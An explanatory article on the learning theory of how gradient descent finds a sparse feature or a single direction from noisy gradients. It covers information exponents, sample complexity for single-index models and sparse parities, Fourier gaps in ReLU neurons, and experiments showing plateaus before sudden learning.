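# How gradient descent learns a sparse feature from noisy gradients: sample complexity and the role of a dominant direction

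## What is a sparse feature, and what does a noisy gradient show of it?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels in a set of examples. In many tasks the label depends on very little of the input, such as three measurements out of fifty or one weighted sum of all fifty. To do well on such a task, a network has to learn the relevant *feature*, which here means a function that depends on a few inputs or on one direction among many. Theorists call this feature learning. It is hard because training has only a finite number of examples, so every step mixes information about the feature with chance patterns in the sample. For simple tasks, theorists have worked out how many examples a network needs to learn the feature, sometimes quite exactly.

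### Loss, gradient and noise

The *loss* measures how far the network's output on an example is from the correct label, often as the squared difference between them. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, then repeats with a new gradient.

The *population gradient* is the gradient averaged over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Ideally each step would use it, but computing it would take unlimited data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it by averaging over a *batch*, which may hold one example or many thousands. The difference between the batch gradient and the population gradient is the *gradient noise*. It averages to zero, and for independent examples its typical size falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples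 averaged, so using four times as many examples halves the noise.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, study tasks in which the population gradient is so weak at the start of training that noise swamps it. The weights then drift roughly as in a random walk, and for a long time the network gets no closer to the feature. These tasks are hard because the loss is nearly flat over a large region, even though it may have no bad local minima.

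A larger batch makes each step less noisy but uses more samples. In one-pass (or online) SGD, which uses each sample once, the number of samples equals the number of steps times the batch size. Barzilai and Shamir expect a larger batch to reduce the number of steps in their bounds without changing the number of samples. Researchers in this field therefore usually count samples rather than steps.

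### Two senses of "sparse"

Researchers use "sparse" in two senses. In the first, the label depends on only k of the d inputs, with k much smaller than d, as when a medical test result depends on two blood values out of two hundred. In the second, the label depends on one direction in input space, meaning one weighted sum of the inputs. All d weights may be non-zero, in which case every input matters a little and only the number of directions is small.

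Both hold at once when the weighted sum has only k non-zero weights. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the dense and the k-sparse direction as separate cases of the same model and arrive at different sample counts for them, so it is useful to note which case a theorem covers.

When the feature is a single direction, the standard test problem is the *single-index model*, in which the label is y = g(u·x). Here x is the input, u is an unknown vector of length 1, u·x is the sum of the entries of x weighted by those of u, and g is a function of one variable called the link function. If g(z) = z, the label is the sum itself, and if g(z) = sign(z), it is a yes-or-no answer. If g(z) = z², the label doesn't show the sign of the sum, and the problem is known as phase retrieval. The inputs are usually independent Gaussian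 numbers, so they contain no information about u without the labels. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) notes that statisticians have long studied such models, and that interest in them as a model of feature learning is more recent.

The test problem for a feature that depends on k of d inputs is the *sparse parity*. Each input is +1 or -1, as if by a fair coin flip, and the label is the product of k of them. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare it to a light bulb with d switches, k of which toggle the bulb regardless of the others' positions. The task is to find those k. This is hard because no single relevant switch, and no group of fewer than k switches, is correlated with the light.

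Neither problem looks much like language or images. Theorists choose them because they can isolate the difficulty of finding a feature and compute it.

### Measuring progress

In a single-index model, we can measure progress with one number, the *overlap* m, which is the cosine of the angle between a learned weight vector and the true direction u. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. When the dimension d is high, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to any given one, so a random start has an overlap of about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 for d = 10,000.

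Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, divide training into a search phase, in which the overlap is still negligible, and a descent phase, in which it climbs quickly towards 1. The border between them is *weak recovery*, which means that the overlap stays above some fixed positive number, such as 0.05, as d grows. The overlap of a random guess shrinks with d, and the chance that a random vector achieves weak recovery is exponentially small in d. Strong recovery means that the overlap approaches 1. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), a study of how the learning rate affects SGD on single-index models, existing analyses find that the bottleneck is reaching weak recovery, and going from there to strong recovery takes only about d more samples.

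*Sample complexity* is how the number of samples needed to succeed grows with d. Statements such as "about d" or "about d²" leave out constant factors, and often logarithms too. They describe the trend as d grows, but on a problem of modest size a constant factor of 50 can matter more than the exponent.

### A linear example in full

In the easiest case, each of d = 10,000 inputs is +1 or -1 at random, and the label equals input 1. This is a sparse parity with k = 1, and also a linear single-index model whose direction u has a 1 in its first entry and 0 everywhere else.

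Let the network be a single linear neuron with output w·x, starting at w = 0, with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient for one example is -(y - w·x)x, which is -yx at w = 0. The first step of gradient descent therefore moves the weights along the average of yx over the n samples. Because the label is input 1, the first entry of this average is the mean of input 1 squared, which is exactly 1 for random signs and would be near 1 for Gaussian inputs. Every other entry averages n products of unrelated signs, so its population value is 0 and its sample value is noise of size about 1/√n.

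With n = 100, a typical noise entry is about 0.1, and the largest of the 9,999 is about 0.4. Entry 1 is 1, so the right input is easy to pick out. The task requires fewer than 100 samples. A wrong input agrees with the label on all n samples with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, so with 20 samples the chance that any of the 9,999 wrong inputs matches perfectly is below 1%. The number of samples needed therefore grows only as log d, so doubling the number of inputs requires about one more sample.

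The gradient's noise entries are each small, but there are so many that their squares add up to about d/n = 100. The noise part therefore has length about 10, while the signal has length 1. The cosine between the gradient and the true direction is 1/√(1 + (d-1)/n), or about 0.1. This is about ten times the typical cosine for a random vector, but the gradient is still nearly at a right angle to the true direction.

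| Samples n | Typical noise entry | Largest noise entry | Length of all noise | Cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 3.2 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.3 | 0.95 |

After one step along the 100-sample gradient, the neuron's output has the correct sign on a new example about 54% of the time, compared with about 84% after a step along the 10,000-sample gradient. Yet setting all but the largest entry of the 100-sample gradient to zero would give a perfect classifier. Finding the right coordinate takes about log d samples, whereas pointing the whole weight vector in the right direction takes about d. The gradient achieves weak recovery when n is a tenth of d, because the cosine stays at about 0.30 however large d becomes. If n grows only as log d, the cosine falls towards zero.

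Barzilai and Shamir analyse this task and trace the discrepancy to geometry. Euclidean distance adds up the errors in all the entries, and estimating an arbitrary average vector closely enough in that distance takes about d samples in the worst case. But here the error is spread thinly over thousands of entries, so it hardly affects a method that compares entries one by one.

Picking out the largest entry works only because u has a single non-zero entry. If the label were instead a dense sum, with all 10,000 weights equal to 1/√d = 0.01, the average of label times input would have a signal of 0.01 in every entry, under noise of 0.1 when n = 100. The cosine would still be about 0.1, but no entry would stand out. Learning a dense direction takes about d samples, even in principle.

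Much of this holds even when the label is not linear. Bruna and Hsu show that for Gaussian inputs, the average of label times input points along u in expectation for any link function whose mean slope is non-zero, such as a smoothed step like tanh. Its squared error relative to the signal is about d/n. They also describe a modified estimator for when we know that only s weights matter, which is restricted to vectors with at most s non-zero weights and needs about s·log(d/s) samples. But for g(z) = z² the mean slope is zero, so the average of label times input contains no signal and the first step from w = 0 makes no useful progress. How much more data one-pass SGD then needs depends on a property of the link function called its information exponent.

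*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on training large language models, discusses the noise scale, a ratio of gradient noise to gradient signal that predicts the critical batch size, beyond which more examples per step bring diminishing returns. For the linear example, this ratio is d - 1, or 9,999, the batch size at which noise and signal have equal length. The report cites measurements on language models by Merrill and colleagues in which the commonly used simplified version of the ratio could fall short of the directly measured critical batch size by orders of magnitude, and could follow a different trend during training. One reason to expect a mismatch is that the linear example covers only the first step, with noise equally large in all the irrelevant directions, while the noise in a real network is uneven and changes during training. The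 1/√n law still holds for a single gradient in a real network, but a sample count from the linear example does not transfer.

### Samples in principle and samples in practice

Counting the candidate answers gives the number of samples that suffice in principle. A sparse parity with d inputs has one candidate for each set of k inputs, and each label is +1 or -1, so it can at best halve the list. About k·log d samples are therefore enough, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. With d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 candidates. Singling one out takes at least about 15 samples, and with 21 the chance that any wrong set fits every sample is below 1%.

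To use so few samples, though, a learner has to go through the list of possible sets. That is quick for 19,600 sets, but with d = 10,000 and k = 3 there are about 167 billion, and the number grows roughly as d^k. Partly correct guesses don't help narrow the search. Barak and colleagues stress that a guess with two of the three inputs right has exactly zero correlation with the label, the same as a guess with none right.

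If the labels have no errors, one can rewrite each example as an equation in arithmetic modulo 2 and solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time. This takes about d samples and little computing time, but it fails when a small fraction of the labels are wrong. For the noisy problem, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states that no known algorithm has a running time that grows substantially more slowly than d to the power k, even with unlimited examples. The problem's hardness is an unproved conjecture, but cryptographers have been confident enough in it to build encryption schemes on it.

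Gradient descent needs far more samples than the task requires in principle. In the setting that Barak and colleagues analyse, the first gradient of a single neuron contains enough information to identify the right set, but the signal is so faint that detecting it takes about d to the power k-1 samples. For d = 50 and k = 3, that is about 2,500 samples, against 15 to 21 in principle. Edelman and colleagues prove that a wider network, more training steps or a lucky initialization can make up for missing data, as long as the combination is large enough relative to the number of candidate sets. Their impossibility proof allows worst-case gradient noise. Ordinary sampling noise isn't worst-case, so the proof may be too pessimistic about actual SGD.

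In small experiments reported in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of how the learning rule affects which solution a network reaches, networks with ordinary training learned a parity of 3 out of 20 inputs perfectly from about 300 examples. They used each example many times. 300 is well above the counting limit of 11, but the study tried only two dataset sizes, about 300 and about 2,000, so fewer examples might be enough.

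Single-index models have a similar gap, but it starts from about d samples, which suffice in principle. Bruna and Hsu describe a method that lays a fine grid over all possible directions and chooses the one that fits the data best. The grid has exponentially many points, so the method is impractical for large d. Link functions with a non-zero mean slope don't need the grid, since the simple average above already succeeds with about d samples. For g(z) = z²·exp(-z²), whose mean slope is zero, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues takes about d² samples, which matches the known lower bound for a broad class of noise-tolerant methods up to logarithmic factors. At d = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is a hundred million samples instead of ten thousand.

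## How does one direction grow out of the noise?

A single neuron can show how a direction emerges from noisy gradients. Suppose the labels follow a single-index model y = g(u·x) with independent Gaussian inputs, and the neuron outputs g(w·x). The neuron already has the right link function, so training only has to turn its weight vector w towards u. Ben Arous and colleagues analyse this neuron under one-pass SGD with squared-error loss. Each step uses one example and then rescales w to length 1, which keeps w on the unit sphere, so theorists call the method spherical SGD.

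Gaussian inputs have the same distribution in every direction, so the population loss depends on w only through the overlap m. Each step changes m by a drift from the population gradient, which moves m towards 1, plus an error from the gradient noise, which averages to zero. The number of samples needed depends mainly on how strong the drift is at the start, when m is only about 1/√d.

### The information exponent

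To calculate the drift, Ben Arous and colleagues write the link function as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. Apart from the constant, the first three are z, z² - 1 and z³ - 3z. These polynomials are useful here because those of different degrees are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. When the overlap is m, w·x and u·x have correlation m, and their degree-j polynomials have correlation m^j. At an overlap of 0.01, the correlation is 0.01 for degree 1, 0.0001 for degree 2 and 0.000001 for degree 3.

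The population loss follows directly from this rule:

population loss = 2·Σ c_j²·(1 - m^j) + constant

Here c_j is the coefficient of the degree-j polynomial in g, with each polynomial scaled to variance 1, and the sum starts at j = 1. The *information exponent* p is the lowest degree in this sum whose coefficient is not zero. When m is tiny, the degree-p term outweighs all the others, so the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(p-1).

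The exponent is 1 whenever the link function has a non-zero mean slope. Examples are g(z) = z, the sigmoid and ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For z² and |z| the exponent is 2. The function z³ has exponent 1 because it equals (z³ - 3z) + 3z and so contains a linear part. Without that part, the remaining function z³ - 3z has exponent 3.

Other problems fit the same scheme. Finding the direction in which a stream of data varies most has exponent 2, as does finding the axis between two equally common clusters placed symmetrically around zero. If one cluster is more common, the exponent drops to 1 because the average of the data already points towards the larger cluster.

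An exponent above 1 requires an exact cancellation, which is easy to arrange in a theorem but unlikely in real data. A near-cancellation can still slow learning at realistic values of d. For example, z³ - 2.9z has exponent 1 because a linear part of 0.1z is left over. Yet at d = 10,000, the drift alone still takes about half as long to carry the overlap from 0.01 to 0.5 as it does for z³ - 3z. The leftover linear part gives a clear advantage only when d is much larger. The exponent describes the trend as d grows, but the time needed on a given problem also depends on the sizes of the coefficients.

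### A drift that feeds on itself

While the overlap is small, one step of SGD changes it as follows:

new m ≈ m + (δ/d)·C·m^(p-1) + (δ/d)·error

The learning rate is δ/d, where δ is the step-size parameter. The constant C is positive and depends on g. The error is the part of the gradient noise that points along u, and its typical size doesn't depend on d.

Without the error, the drift is constant when p = 1, so the overlap m grows linearly. When p = 2, the drift is proportional to m, so the overlap grows exponentially. When p = 3, it grows faster still, because doubling the overlap quadruples the drift, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

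With d = 10,000, a starting overlap of 0.01, C = 1 and time measured in units of d/δ steps, the overlap reaches 0.5 after about 0.5 units for p = 1, 3.9 for p = 2 and 98 for p = 3. For p = 3, about half of that time is spent on the first doubling, from 0.01 to 0.02, and more than nine-tenths has passed when the overlap reaches 0.1. On a plot, the neuron's overlap looks flat for a long time and then rises suddenly, although the same equation governs the whole curve.

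For p of 3 or more, the first doubling therefore sets the time scale. The overlap must gain another 1/√d at a speed of about (δ/d)·(1/√d)^(p-1), which takes about d^(p/2)/δ steps. For p = 2, there are about log d doublings of equal length, so the drift takes d·log d/δ steps. For p = 1, it takes d/δ.

### What the noise costs

A larger δ lowers these counts but also amplifies the noise. For p = 3 and d = 10,000, the noise in each of the first steps is about ten thousand times larger than the drift (about 1 versus 0.0001, in units of δ/d). The neuron can still learn because the drift always has the same sign, while the noise mostly cancels across steps. Over n steps, the total drift grows in proportion to n and the total noise only in proportion to √n.

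After n steps, the accumulated error in the overlap is about δ√n/d. If this is larger than the starting overlap of 1/√d, it can cancel that overlap before the drift has amplified it. To keep the error smaller than the starting overlap, δ must be below about √(d/n).

The two conditions together determine how many samples are needed. For p ≥ 3, the drift requires n ≥ d^(p/2)/δ, and δ can be at most √(d/n). Substituting the largest allowed δ gives n ≥ d^(p/2)·√(n/d), which simplifies to n ≥ d^(p-1). For p = 3, this is d² samples, with δ at about 1/√d. The same substitution gives d samples for p = 1 and d·log² d for p = 2.

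The rescaling imposes the same limit on δ for a different reason. The gradient noise is about 1 along u, but its total length is about √d because it also has components in all the other directions. Each step therefore adds a sideways component of length δ/√d to w, which makes w longer. Rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks the overlap by a fraction of about δ²/(2d). Over n steps these losses add up to δ²n/(2d), which stays moderate only if δ is at most about √(d/n).

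| Exponent p | Example | Drift at small overlap m | Samples, without constants | At d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, z³, ReLU | constant | d | 10,000 |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | proportional to m | d·log d | 92,000 |
| 3 | z³ - 3z | proportional to m² | d² | 100 million |
| 4 | z⁴ - 6z² + 3 | proportional to m³ | d³ | 1 trillion |

Ben Arous and colleagues make this argument rigorous by proving how many samples are enough and how many are too few. For p of 3 or more, somewhat more than d^(p-1)·log² d samples bring the overlap to 1, while with far fewer than d^(p-1) it stays near zero for the whole run. The second result assumes that δ stays within the limit above. If δ can be any constant, their argument rules out success only up to about d^(p/2) samples. For p = 2, they prove that somewhat more than d·log² d samples are enough and that far fewer than d·log d are too few.

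The count is this low because the argument follows the overlap along its path. Bruna and Hsu contrast it with a cruder argument that compares the signal with the full length of the noise, √(d/n), everywhere on the sphere. That argument requires d^p samples. Following the path reduces this by a factor of d, because only the noise along u can directly raise or lower the overlap.

*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (2023) notes that one-pass SGD is already optimal for exponents 1 and 2, up to logarithmic factors. For higher exponents, other methods need far fewer samples.

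The constants are known for g(z) = z². *Escaping mediocrity* (Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) approximates the path of the overlap by a differential equation and solves it. With noiseless labels, the best step size and d = 3,000, the resulting formula gives about 43,000 samples to reach an overlap of 0.2, or 14 per input dimension. Doubling that step size stops learning, because the shrinkage from rescaling then cancels the drift. The sample count grows as d·log d, so the second logarithm in the guarantee of Ben Arous and colleagues seems unnecessary for this link function.

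Arnaboldi and colleagues found that adding a noise term to their equation hardly changed the time the neuron took to escape the flat region, although it reproduced the scatter between simulated runs. They also found that widening the network speeds up the escape by only a constant factor. When the labels have no noise, even an infinitely wide layer of these neurons, with a fixed output layer, escapes at most six times sooner than a single neuron.

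### Search and descent

Training divides into search and descent because the drift grows. During the search, the accumulated error is about as large as the overlap itself, so two runs with the same settings can end the search at quite different times. Once the overlap is well above zero, the drift dominates. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the run then stays close to the path it would take with the population gradient, and that the descent needs only about d samples whatever the exponent.

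Nearly all the data therefore goes into the search when p is 2 or more. For p = 2, the descent's share shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/log d. For p = 3, it shrinks as 1/d, so at d = 10,000 the descent would use about ten thousand of the hundred million samples, given a step size suited to the descent. If the step size δ stays at the 0.01 that the search required, the descent takes about d/δ steps, or a million samples, which is still only 1% of the total. For p = 1, the drift is strong from the beginning and there is no separate search.

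Ben Arous and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations at d = 3,000. They trained the neuron four times from random starts for each of two link functions, using 100d samples (300,000) for z² and 30,000d (90 million) for z³ - 3z. In both cases the overlap stayed near zero for most of the run and then rose steeply. They also compared z³, z² and z³ - 3z as link functions on the same inputs. The overlap began to rise on very different time scales for the three functions, in the order of their exponents.

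They then repeated the experiment from a *warm start*, an initial weight vector that already has an overlap of 0.5 with u. For both link functions, 500d samples, or 1.5 million, were enough, and all the runs stayed close to the population path. For z³ - 3z, that is a sixtieth of the data used from a random start. The simulations confirm that almost all the difficulty of z³ - 3z lies in the search. They can't confirm the exponents in the theorems because they used only one value of d, and the sample counts are the lengths of the runs, not measured minimums.

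A warm start can help even when its overlap is well below 0.5. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Minh and Imaizumi, 2025) gives a sample count that depends on the starting overlap m₀. For inputs with equal variance in every direction and p of 3 or more, the count is about d·m₀^(-2(p-2)). With p = 4 and d = 10,000, a random start at 0.01 requires about a trillion samples, while a start at 0.1 requires about a hundred million, ten thousand times fewer. For p = 1 the starting overlap does not change the order of the count, and for p = 2 it changes only a logarithmic factor.

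### Training without the sphere

The derivation assumes that w has a fixed length, that the inputs vary equally in all directions, and that the neuron's activation is the true link function. It also assumes a positive starting overlap, which half of all random starts have. For an even function such as z², the sign doesn't matter because w and -w give the same output. With an odd exponent such as 3, a negative overlap first drifts up to zero, where the drift vanishes.

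Practitioners do not normally rescale a neuron's weight vector w after every step, so its length matters. A step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. If noise makes w much longer, the same gradient hardly changes the direction of w.

Braun and colleagues study this for a single ReLU neuron trained with ordinary SGD and a loss that rewards correlation between output and label. They split w into a part along u and a perpendicular part, and track both. With a small enough learning rate, the length of w stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times its initial value until the overlap reaches a constant. The overlap then follows nearly the same equation as on the sphere, and for p ≥ 3 the sample count is again about d^(p-1). Ordinary and spherical SGD also behave similarly in their simulations.

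Their proof covers only weak recovery. For the descent phase, where w can grow along with the overlap, they give a heuristic calculation instead of a theorem. Barzilai and Shamir prove that, for a broad class of networks, ordinary SGD needs at least about d^(p-1) samples when p is 2 or more. The sphere therefore seems to simplify the proof rather than cause the difficulty, at least when the inputs vary equally in all directions.

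Real inputs rarely have equal variance in every direction. For unequal variances, Braun and colleagues measure the overlap as the correlation between w·x and u·x, and replace d with an *effective dimension*, which is the total variance of the inputs divided by their variance along u. In one simulation, they set d = 1,000 and g(z) = z² - 1, and made the variance along u seven times that in any other direction. This lowers the effective dimension to about 144 and raises the typical starting overlap from 0.03 to 0.08. The neuron learned much faster than with equal variances.

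Ordinary SGD benefits from this without any information about the variances. Braun and colleagues, citing earlier work by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues, point out that spherical SGD can fail on such inputs unless the rescaling accounts for the variances. The gain depends on the inputs varying strongly in the direction that matters for the label, and the theorem excludes directions in which they hardly vary.

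Braun and colleagues also suggest raising the learning rate during training, since training can tolerate more noise when the overlap is larger. This follows from the drift equation, but their experiment supports it only weakly. Although they report faster learning, the learning rate rises by less than 1% over the whole run with the settings they list.

### When the neuron has the wrong link function

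So far the neuron has had the same link function as the labels, an advantage that real networks lack. If the neuron instead has its own activation function with Hermite coefficients b_j, and the labels have coefficients c_j, the part of the population loss that depends on the overlap m is -2·Σ b_j·c_j·m^j. When the functions match, every product b_j·c_j is a square and each term pushes the overlap up, but when they differ, some products can be negative or zero.

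Ben Arous and colleagues consider labels that combine a degree-2 and a degree-4 polynomial. If both products are positive, the neuron learns the direction with d samples times a power of log d. If the degree-2 product is zero and the degree-4 product is positive, the exponent rises to 4 and the neuron needs about d³ samples, even though the labels themselves may have an exponent of 2.

The overlap can also stall partway. Suppose that the degree-2 product is positive and the degree-4 product is equally large but negative. At first the degree-2 term dominates and the overlap m grows. As m rises, the degree-4 term grows faster, and the two cancel at m = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The neuron achieves weak recovery, but its overlap stops growing at that point. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024), which studies networks that learn many directions at once, describes this effect as a repulsive force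 from the higher-order terms. Its proof therefore has to assume that the loss keeps falling all the way to full overlap.

In the worst cases the overlap never grows, even with more data. If the degree-2 product is negative, zero overlap is a local minimum of the population loss, and SGD does not escape it in any number of steps polynomial in d. If the labels are z² - 1 and the neuron is linear, all the products are zero, so the loss is flat and w moves around the sphere at random.

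ReLU also has such a gap. It equals half of z plus half of |z|, so its Hermite expansion contains degree 1 and the even degrees but no odd degree above 1. Labels of the form z³ - 3z therefore produce no drift in a ReLU neuron without a bias, the constant usually added to w·x. The result of Braun and colleagues for p of 3 or more applies only to even exponents, because its assumption about the coefficients cannot hold for odd ones.

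No single activation function suits every task. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) points out that replacing the link function g with -g flips the sign of all its coefficients, so an activation function that matches one will mismatch the other. The paper therefore gives each neuron a randomly chosen activation function. Each neuron then has a chance of having coefficients that suit the labels, and that chance doesn't shrink as d grows. In a wide layer, some neurons will be able to find the direction even if most cannot. This benefit of width differs from the sixfold speed-up that Arnaboldi and colleagues calculated, because it can determine whether a network learns the direction at all.

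## How can a gradient reveal a feature that no single input predicts?

In a sparse parity with two or more relevant inputs, no single input is correlated with the label, so a linear neuron cannot learn the task from any amount of data. Ordinary networks still learn sparse parities by gradient descent, which Barak and colleagues attribute to the networks' nonlinearity. Whether a ReLU neuron is active depends on all its inputs together, which makes the gradient slightly larger for relevant inputs than for irrelevant ones.

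### The gradient of one ReLU neuron

Suppose a single ReLU neuron has an odd number d of ±1 inputs and all its weights equal 1. It is active, meaning its output is above zero, when more than half of its inputs are +1. If the neuron is trained on the *correlation loss*, which is minus the label y times the output, each example that activates it pushes weight i by y·x_i, where x_i is input i. The other examples leave the weights unchanged.

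If input i is relevant, the label y contains x_i as a factor. Since x_i² = 1, multiplying y by x_i cancels that factor and leaves the product of the other k-1 relevant inputs. If input i is irrelevant, y·x_i is a product of k+1 inputs. The population gradient therefore measures how strongly the neuron's activity correlates with a product of k-1 inputs when input i is relevant, and with a product of k+1 inputs when it is irrelevant.

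The neuron's activity is a simple transformation of the *majority function*, which is +1 if most inputs are +1 and -1 otherwise. A *Fourier coefficient* is the correlation between a function and a product of inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the product. Apart from its sign, each gradient entry is half a Fourier coefficient of the majority function. The coefficient has degree k-1 for relevant inputs and k+1 for irrelevant ones.

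A majority vote correlates with products of a few inputs because the remaining inputs sometimes tie or nearly tie. With 101 inputs, one input decides the majority only if the other 100 split evenly. This happens with probability 0.08, so the degree-1 coefficient is 0.08. For a product of three inputs, the coefficient depends on how the other 98 split. An even split contributes -0.0402, and a two-vote margin for either side contributes +0.0394. These nearly cancel, leaving a degree-3 coefficient of -0.0008.

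### The Fourier gap

A function has a *Fourier gap* of γ if its Fourier coefficient on the parity with any one relevant input removed is at least γ larger in magnitude than its coefficient on the parity with any one irrelevant input added. When the gradient has this gap, estimating every entry to within γ/2 is enough to find the feature, because the k largest estimates in magnitude then belong to the k relevant inputs. With n samples, each entry has a sampling error of about 1/√n, so this takes about (log d)/γ² samples, where the log d factor arises because all d entries must be accurate at once.

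A counting argument bounds the size of the gap. The squared Fourier coefficients of the majority function add up to 1. There are roughly d^(k-1) products of k-1 inputs, and by symmetry their coefficients all have the same size, so each is at most about d^(-(k-1)/2). Barak and colleagues use the exact formula for these coefficients to show that the gap is of this order when k is even. Finding the relevant inputs therefore takes about d^(k-1) samples, the same power of d that one-pass SGD needs for a single-index model with information exponent k.

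For d = 101, the formula gives these values:

| Relevant inputs k | Entry for a relevant input | Entry for an irrelevant input | Samples for equal clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.00040 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00040 | 0.000012 | 98 million |
| 6 | 0.000012 | 0.0000007 | 100 billion |

Each example contributes +1, -1 or 0 to a gradient entry, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Averaging over 10,000 samples reduces the noise to about 0.007. For k = 2, the two relevant entries are then more than five standard deviations from zero, while the largest of the 99 irrelevant entries is typically about 0.02. For k = 4, the relevant entries are 99 times smaller, so separating them from the noise equally well takes 99² times as many samples, or about 98 million. Both sample counts are about 100 times d^(k-1), which is 101 for k = 2 and about a million for k = 4, because the power law omits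 a constant factor.

For odd k, the calculation gives no signal because the majority function's even-degree coefficients are all zero. The neuron then needs a bias, which shifts its threshold away from an equal split and makes those coefficients non-zero.

Label noise weakens the signal without removing it. If 49% of the labels are flipped at random, every entry of the population gradient shrinks to 2% of its size, so reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio requires 2,500 times as many samples.

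### From the gap to a trained network

A single ReLU neuron cannot compute a parity, even once the relevant inputs are found. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn to compute it. Each neuron starts with random weights of +1 or -1, and the random choice affects the signs of the gradient entries but not their sizes. The first training step uses a very large batch and erases the starting weights through weight decay, a term that shrinks weights at each step. Afterwards, the weights on the relevant inputs are about 1/(2k) in size, and the others are close to zero.

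In some neurons, all k relevant weights have the same sign. These neurons respond to how many relevant inputs are +1, and the parity depends only on that number. A random neuron has matching signs with probability 2^(1-k), so a width of roughly 2^k·k, times a logarithmic factor, supplies enough of these neurons with suitable biases. The remaining steps train only the output layer, which is a convex problem and therefore has no bad local minima.

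The proof uses a batch of about d^k examples, d times as many as it takes to pick out the relevant inputs. It uses the extra examples because the small errors in nearly d irrelevant weights add up, as in the linear example with 10,000 inputs.

This first step uses a much larger learning rate than ordinary training. For d = 101 and k = 4, the proof's formula gives a rate of about 310, while the experiments used rates between 0.001 and 1. The guarantee also requires more than 32,000 inputs for k = 2 and more than 500,000 for k = 4. It therefore establishes a mechanism and a rate of growth, but it doesn't cover any of the networks in the experiments.

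Later proofs need fewer samples. According to *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), Glasgow (2023) showed that about d samples are enough for k = 2, and Kou and colleagues (2024) showed that about d^(k-1) are enough for any fixed k. Both match the lower bounds for statistical query methods, which learn only from noisy averages over the data.

In deeper networks, the later layers can give the first layer a gradient signal that it would lack on its own. Barak and colleagues built a three-layer network whose neurons square their weighted sums. One such layer can represent only products of two inputs, so if it is trained alone, its gradient for a parity of four inputs is exactly zero. When all the layers trained together, the first layer's gradient also depended on the layers above it. The network then learned the parity in all ten runs of each setting, with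 up to 30 inputs.

### Fifteen kinds of network

Barak and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training succeeds without the special first step. They tried 15 network configurations:

- six two-layer networks, with ReLU or polynomial activations and 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons
- eight single neurons with oscillating activations, such as a sine wave
- one network that multiplies k weighted sums together

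Each configuration was trained on parities of 2, 3 or 4 inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. The experiments also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024.

Every combination of settings succeeded, meaning that for at least one of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps. This criterion is lenient, since it allows up to 20 runs to fail and allows the best learning rate to be chosen afterwards, but with large enough batches nearly all runs converged. Small versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, also learned parities. They needed batches of at least 16 and the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

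These successes show that the special first step is unnecessary on small problems, but they don't establish that the Fourier gap is responsible. With 30 inputs and k = 4 there are only 27,405 candidate sets, so a procedure that tried one random set per step would also usually find the right one within 100,000 steps.

### Evidence against random search

Experiments by Barak and colleagues suggest that SGD does not find a solution by random search, with noise moving the weights around until they happen to land near one. Such a search has no memory, so its chance of success is the same at every step. Out of a million runs, about 10,000 would finish within the first hundredth of the average time. The experiments included a million trials and found no such early successes. Some runs took far longer than the median, but none finished in much less.

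The starting weights also affected learning time more than they would in a random search. Learning times were similar across runs that used the same starting weights but different examples, and they differed considerably between starting weights. This fits a process in which the initial gradient already contains the signal and training amplifies it.

If each neuron searched independently, a network with a thousand times as many neurons would learn the task about a thousand times sooner. The team also tested this, training networks with up to three million neurons on parities of 3 inputs out of 30, 40 or 50. Beyond a modest width, the typical learning time stopped falling, and extra neurons mainly helped by making very slow runs rarer.

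The learning time also depended on k. For small d, it grew roughly as a power of d, with an exponent proportional to k, even though neither the networks nor their starting weights favoured sparse solutions. A search through all weight settings would instead take exponentially long in d. For larger d, the learning time grew faster than the initial power law, which a random search through sets of k inputs would not explain either. The team suspects this happens because the weights drift during training, so successive examples estimate slightly different gradients. Whatever the cause, the faster growth makes it unsafe to extrapolate the measured times to hundreds of inputs.

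A ReLU network with 100 neurons learned a parity of 3 out of 50 inputs even with 49% of the labels flipped. Gaussian elimination fails when labels contain errors, so it can't explain this result.

### Progress during the plateau

In most of these runs, the loss and accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then improved suddenly, although the weights changed throughout. Barak and colleagues plotted the weights of a sine-wave neuron and found that those on the relevant inputs grew steadily while the loss was flat. The loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

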